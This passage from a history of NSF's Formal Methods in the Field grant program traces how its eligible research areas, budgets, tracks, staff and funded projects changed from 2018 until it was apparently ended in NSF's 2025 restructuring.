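| 20-613 | February 16, 2021 | The same five, with cyber-human systems renamed human centered computing; other areas if the applicants made a strong case |
| 22-618 | February 15, 2023 | Any area of computing without an established formal-methods community |
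| 24-509 | February 20, 2024 | Any area of computing that would benefit from formal methods |

The first addition, hybrid systems, fit NSF's definition poorly. A hybrid system combines a digital controller, which moves between separate states, with a physical process that changes continuously, so the imaginary warehouse robot would now have been covered. But most cyber-physical systems are hybrid in this sense, and the same solicitation still listed them among the areas where formal methods had succeeded. Cyber-physical systems also already had their own NSF program.

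A year later NSF replaced hybrid systems with embedded systems, without giving a reason. The two overlap a great deal, because the software in an embedded system, such as a car's brake controller, often has to meet requirements about a continuous physical environment. NSF's description of hybrid systems had mentioned classical problems of control theory, such as designing a controller automatically, but its description of embedded systems focused more on real-time behavior, unpredictable network traffic and malicious interference.

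Under NSF 20-613, applicants could propose an area outside the five named fields if they made a strong case that it did not yet benefit from formal methods and would be a good addition. The archived text refers to an NSF guide that took effect in October 2021, so NSF may have added this option after the first deadline. The eligibility rules still required an expert in one of the five fields. NSF did fund work in other areas. Pavithra Prabhakar told NSF's 2022 meeting that the program had supported work on compilers for quantum circuits, the verification of computational physics, and the synthesis of microfluidic chips, which move tiny amounts of liquid.

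In July 2022 NSF opened the program to every area of computing that lacked an established formal-methods community, while keeping the five earlier fields as priorities. Applicants now had to show that their area qualified, a judgment NSF had made itself in 2018. NSF also removed hardware from its list of areas where formal methods had succeeded.

For the 2024 competition, NSF no longer required applicants to argue that their area lacked formal methods, only that formal methods were appropriate for it. In that year's solicitation, NSF named distributed systems, one of the original four fields, as an area where researchers had already used formal methods. It still wrote that formal methods researchers and researchers in the other fields worked largely independently. It also still required a pair of experts and a collaboration plan, and excluded one-sided proposals. Projects now needed the potential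 to make "advances" in both formal methods and the field, instead of the "strong advances" NSF had previously asked for.

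## Who ran the program and what its first rounds funded

### Three divisions and seven program directors

CCF, CNS and IIS jointly sponsored FMitF from the first solicitation to the last, and together they covered both halves of the partnership it required. By NSF's description, CCF supports research on the mathematical and scientific foundations of computing, which include formal methods. CNS supports research on computer systems and networks, which matches the original fields of computer networks and of operating and distributed systems. IIS deals with artificial intelligence and with the roles of people and computers, which fits machine learning and cyber-human systems. The solicitations do not formally assign fields to divisions, but the staff list is consistent with these matches.

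NSF named seven program directors in 2018: Nina Amla, Anindya Banerjee, Dan Cosley, Darleen Fisher, Sol Greenspan, Samee Khan and Weng-Keen Wong. The second solicitation lists Amla, Banerjee and Greenspan in CCF, Fisher and Khan in CNS, and Cosley in IIS. Wong was no longer listed, but had done machine learning research and so probably came from IIS.

Having directors from all three divisions helped the program choose reviewers, since a director in CNS would know which networking researchers could judge a proposal's contribution to networking.

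The divisions ran the program together, but CCF had the leading role. In the second solicitation, NSF made CCF responsible for receiving proposals, checking that they followed the rules, selecting which to fund and negotiating the budgets. At the 2022 meeting of grant holders, Margaret Martonosi introduced CCF's director, Dilma Da Silva, as the lead division director for the program. The three CCF program directors also ran Software and Hardware Foundations, which had been the closest thing to FMitF before 2018. *NSF/SHF Announcement* (2021), which Amla, Banerjee and Greenspan signed as directors of Software and Hardware Foundations, also reminded researchers of FMitF's next deadline. It is unclear how much each division paid, because the solicitations give only a combined budget.

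Da Silva credited Amla as the program's pioneer and said that Amla still took every opportunity to promote it. Da Silva also said that the former CCF directors Rao Kosaraju and Rance Cleaveland had worked with NSF's leadership to allocate the money, although their identities are not quite certain because the machine-made transcript on NSF's website garbles both names. Da Silva had joined NSF only three months earlier and was presumably repeating what colleagues had said, but paid the tribute publicly and believed that both former directors were in the audience.

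Most of the founding staff later left the program. NSF recruits many of its officials as rotators, academics who take leave from a university for a few years. Da Silva, Martonosi and Pavithra Prabhakar were all rotators. NSF's *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF) PI Meeting* lists eight program directors for the 2022 meeting, but only Banerjee and Cosley were from the original seven. By the last solicitation, Banerjee was the only one of the seven left.

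The Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure (OAC), which supports computing infrastructure for scientific research, took part only in the second and third solicitations, for the competitions of January 2019 and January 2020. NSF did not mention its arrival or departure in the revision notes. OAC joined when NSF introduced grants for software tools, which would suit an office concerned with infrastructure, but those grants continued after it left. Researchers who wanted to verify scientific software could also apply to a separate NSF solicitation that combined numerical computing with formal reasoning about programs.

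### The first competition

NSF 18-536 has no posting date, but the program was public by February 21, 2018. On that day NSF sent *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF) Program Webinar* (2018), a notice of a one-hour online session on March 2. On March 8 it sent another notice with the same title, for a session on March 14. The second session may have repeated or replaced the first.

Proposals were due on May 8, about 11 weeks after the first notice and just under eight weeks after the second webinar. That left little time to find a partner in another area, agree on a problem that interested both sides and plan up to four years of work, so the first competition probably favored pairs who already knew each other. If so, some of the early grants mainly supported existing collaborations, which makes it harder to tell what the partnership rule achieved.

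NSF had $8 million in total and expected to make about eight awards of up to $1 million each. Over four years, a $1 million grant comes to $250,000 a year, which at least two research groups would usually have shared.

In the 2019 talk on NSF's support for formal methods, Amla names five FMitF awards whose numbers begin with 18, which marks them as first-round grants. Amla doesn't give their amounts, and the five are only examples, so NSF may have made more. There may also be fewer projects than awards, because when researchers at several universities apply together, each university may submit its own linked proposal and receive its own award.

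NSF usually aims to answer within six months, which would have put the first decisions in early November 2018 at the latest. Proposals for the next competition were due on January 15, 2019. The rule changes in the second solicitation therefore can't have been a response to the first-round projects' results, because NSF made them before any of those projects had time to produce much.

### What the first projects set out to do

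RedLeaf, led by Zvonimir Rakamarić, aimed to build a verified operating system in Rust, a programming language with strict rules about which part of a program may use each piece of memory. These rules make verification easier. Suppose a program sets x to 1 and then writes 2 to the location that a pointer y refers to. In many languages, a verifier cannot conclude that x is still 1 until it has proved that y points somewhere else. A large program may require thousands of these proofs. Rust's compiler prevents one part of a program from changing a value while another part is using it, so an SMT solver can skip most of them.

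*RedLeaf*, an early paper from the project, applies this idea to firmware, the low-level software built into devices. The researchers expected the approach to scale to a small operating-system kernel. They also argued that Rust's safety checks were practical even under very tight speed and memory constraints. The project is a good example of what NSF was asking for because its proof technique depends on a language that systems programmers had other reasons to use.

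OpenRDC sought new ways to program and verify network control planes that are divided among several controllers. The control plane is the software that decides where traffic should go. When several controllers share this work, one may act on outdated information about what the others have done. For example, after a cable fails, one controller might redirect traffic from switch A to switch B just as another redirects it from B to A. Each decision could be sensible alone, but together they send the traffic in circles.

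A second networking project, led by Xiaokang Qiu, used synthesis. A network engineer would write a specification and a sketch (a program with parts left blank). A tool would then fill in the blanks and translate the result into low-level settings for the switches.

Todd Millstein's project concerned probabilistic programs, which describe a random process so that a computer can work out how likely an outcome is, given some evidence. Suppose such a program flips two fair coins, and the evidence is that at least one landed heads. Of the four equally likely results, three fit the evidence and one of those has two heads, so the probability of two heads is:

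`P(two heads | at least one head) = 1/3`

The possible results of flipping a few coins are easy to count by hand, but 100 coins have about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Formal-methods tools called model counters can often count the solutions to a logical formula without listing them. Millstein's project aimed to use model counting and model checking to calculate probabilities in programs with this many possible results. Here the formal technique gave a machine-learning system a better way to do its calculations, rather than proving the system correct.

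The fifth award went to Emina Torlak, for a framework to help developers synthesize efficient, reliable and secure parts of an operating system. Of Amla's five examples, two were for operating systems, two for networks and one for machine learning. None was for cyber-human systems, perhaps because NSF found it harder to attract good proposals in that area, or only because Amla chose other examples. By 2022, according to Prabhakar, all the program's areas were very well represented. Prabhakar's examples in human-centered computing, the later name for cyber-human systems, included tools that help people write programs interactively and work on reducing errors in how people use systems.

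The second-round awards in Amla's talk (those with numbers beginning with 19) partly reflect NSF's rule changes. One project aimed to prove that a hypervisor (software that runs several virtual machines on one computer) worked correctly and protected confidential data. This fits the new rule allowing security research as part of a wider effort at correctness. Another project was to check the safety of connected, highly automated vehicles as they drove on highways, which fits the newly added field of hybrid and dynamical systems. A third tried to bring formal specification into the process of setting internet standards, starting with QUIC, a protocol for carrying web traffic.

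### Smaller research grants and a track for tools

In NSF 18-596, the second solicitation, NSF raised the planned budget to $10 million and lowered the cap on research grants to $750,000. This allowed for about 12 research awards, 50% more than in the first round. The remaining $1 million was for about ten smaller grants in a new track called Transition to Practice.

This track paid researchers to turn successful prototypes into tools that other people could use. A prototype that works for the student who wrote it may be very hard for anyone else to install, let alone apply to their own software. Each grant provided up to $100,000 over at most 18 months. Applicants had to set milestones, explain how they would evaluate the working system, and identify a group of users or an organization that would adopt it early. NSF strongly encouraged them to work with industry.

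NSF dropped the program's central requirement for tool proposals, which did not need two kinds of expert or a collaboration plan. It restricted only the research track to the named fields. The new tools track dealt more directly with the fragile tools that had worried participants in the 2015 workshop. Prabhakar's examples of tool grants in 2022 included work on verifying neural networks, connecting SMT solvers to theorem provers, and reasoning formally about legal conveyances, which transfer property from one owner to another.

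NSF also invited outside organizations to share the cost of projects. If the applicants agreed, a partner's representatives could read the proposal, sit in on the review panel's discussion and talk to the program directors about the reviews. NSF would still choose the projects, and the partner could then decide whether to contribute to any of them.

By the last solicitation, NSF had restored the original cap on research grants and added a third track, for teaching materials.

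| NSF solicitation | Planned budget | Research grants | Tool grants | Education grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-536 | $8 million | About 8, up to $1 million each | None | None |
| 18-596 | $10 million | About 12, up to $750,000 each | About 10, up to $100,000 each | None |
| 24-509 | $10.5 million a year | About 9, up to $1 million each | About 7, up to $150,000 each | About 2, up to $250,000 each |

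The tool grants became larger but fewer, and even at their maximum they took only about a tenth of the budget. Kosaian and colleagues report that when grant holders met in 2024, those who discussed cyber-physical systems said they appreciated the track but that it "does not go far enough". They compared it with the support for Rocq, a theorem prover that INRIA, the French national institute for computing research, funded continuously for more than a decade. They found it frustrating to look for similar long-term support in the United States. A group on systems and security asked whether FMitF could focus more on tool grants.

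The comparison with Rocq is strong, even though people who build tools will naturally want more money for them. Users of a verification tool need someone to fix bugs and keep it working with new software for as long as they depend on it. Raising the cap from $100,000 to $150,000 did little to meet that need, because the grants still ended after two years at most. But a larger share for tools would have left less for the partnerships that NSF created the program to support.

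### Meetings and a student bootcamp

In 2018 NSF wanted FMitF to grow a new research community, and planned a meeting of grant holders for 2020, probably near Washington. The second solicitation required each research project to budget for its formal-methods expert, its field expert and their students to attend. The meeting apparently never took place, most likely because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The University of Iowa's *Formal Methods in the Field PI Meeting* (2024) lists only one earlier meeting, in November 2022.

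The University of Pennsylvania organized the 2022 meeting, which took place online on November 14 and 15, four and a half years after the first proposals were due. Grant holders gave short talks on almost all the projects, and a panel of industry speakers discussed how companies used formal methods. Participants then split into five groups, one for each field NSF listed at the time. This let people in the same field compare methods, but a networking researcher would have met fewer people from machine learning.

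The November 2024 meeting was held in person in Iowa City. The University of Iowa scheduled talks by grant holders, "aspiring PIs", and speakers from NASA and three companies. Emina Torlak, who had received a first-round grant for work on operating systems, spoke for Amazon Web Services about Cedar, a language for specifying who may access what. Human-centered computing had no discussion group, but hardware and cyber-physical systems did, although NSF had named both in 2018 as areas where formal methods had already succeeded.

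In the last solicitation, NSF planned a meeting every year and required both experts on each research project to attend. Iowa's list suggests there was no meeting in 2023.

NSF also paid for training. Natarajan Shankar had run a summer school on formal methods for over a decade, and in the years before 2022 he added a Formal Methods in the Field bootcamp, where students learned to apply the techniques. Prabhakar told NSF's 2022 meeting that this training had been especially useful for students whose universities had few formal-methods courses or no strong research group. Prabhakar was a program director praising something NSF had funded, but the need was real. Two years later, many of the groups at the Iowa meeting noted that formal methods was still not a standard part of US undergraduate degrees.

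The education grants addressed the same need. Applicants could design a separate formal-methods course or add material to a course in another area, and NSF particularly encouraged them to work with institutions that taught little of the subject. More than a decade earlier, the 2012 workshop had recommended adding material to existing courses.

### The end of the program

NSF now marks FMitF's page as archived but gives no date or reason. HigherGov's *Formal Methods in the Field*, a commercial site's copy of the government's grant listing, gives an archive date of June 7, 2025. If NSF closed the program then, it did so eight months before the solicitation's final deadline of February 17, 2026. But the same listing gives a posting date of June 6, 2025, long after the solicitation's first deadline, so the dates may reflect an administrative update rather than a decision to close the program.

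The timing suggests that the program was cut as part of NSF's wider restructuring. *NSF faces radical shake up* (Science, 2025) reported that NSF staff learned in May 2025 that the agency would abolish all 37 of its divisions and drastically reduce the number of programs within them. The article linked the plan partly to President Trump's proposal to cut NSF's budget by 55% for the following fiscal year. A small program that depended on three divisions was easy to cut. This is an inference from the dates, and NSF may have had other reasons.

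FMitF has no clear successor. In July 2025 CISE combined much of its funding in NSF's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025), a solicitation with up to $280 million a year for as many as 600 awards. It replaced three earlier solicitations, including the one for cyber-physical systems, but not FMitF. Software and Hardware Foundations continued within Future CoRe, and its description still included verification. So researchers could still apply for funding for the kind of work FMitF had supported, with the same maximum of $1 million over four years.

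NSF removed the requirement for collaboration plans, along with the special review criteria that some programs had used. A proposal on verified networks could name both Software and Hardware Foundations and the networking program in its title, and program officers would then consider reviewing it jointly. Joint review would still bring in experts from both fields, but NSF set no money aside for such projects, and a team made up entirely of formal-methods researchers could compete for the same grants.

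NSF eliminated its divisions next. It announced the reorganization on December 15, 2025, and AERA's *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria* (2026) reports that directorate heads would now answer to a chief science officer. The University of Florida's *NSF Announces Reorganization* (2026) explains that CISE's existing programs stayed in place under the thematic structure that replaced its divisions. By then, FMitF was probably no longer one of those programs. In principle, fewer internal boundaries could make it easier to fund research that crosses them, which was one of the things FMitF had needed three divisions to do.

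NSF has continued to consolidate its funding. *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone 2026), a statement by the official then performing the director's duties, separates discovery programs from programs that help move discoveries into use. Under this plan, discovery programs do not have to handle later-stage development, and companies may share the cost of the programs that do. FMitF had offered grants for both new theory and usable tools in the same solicitation.
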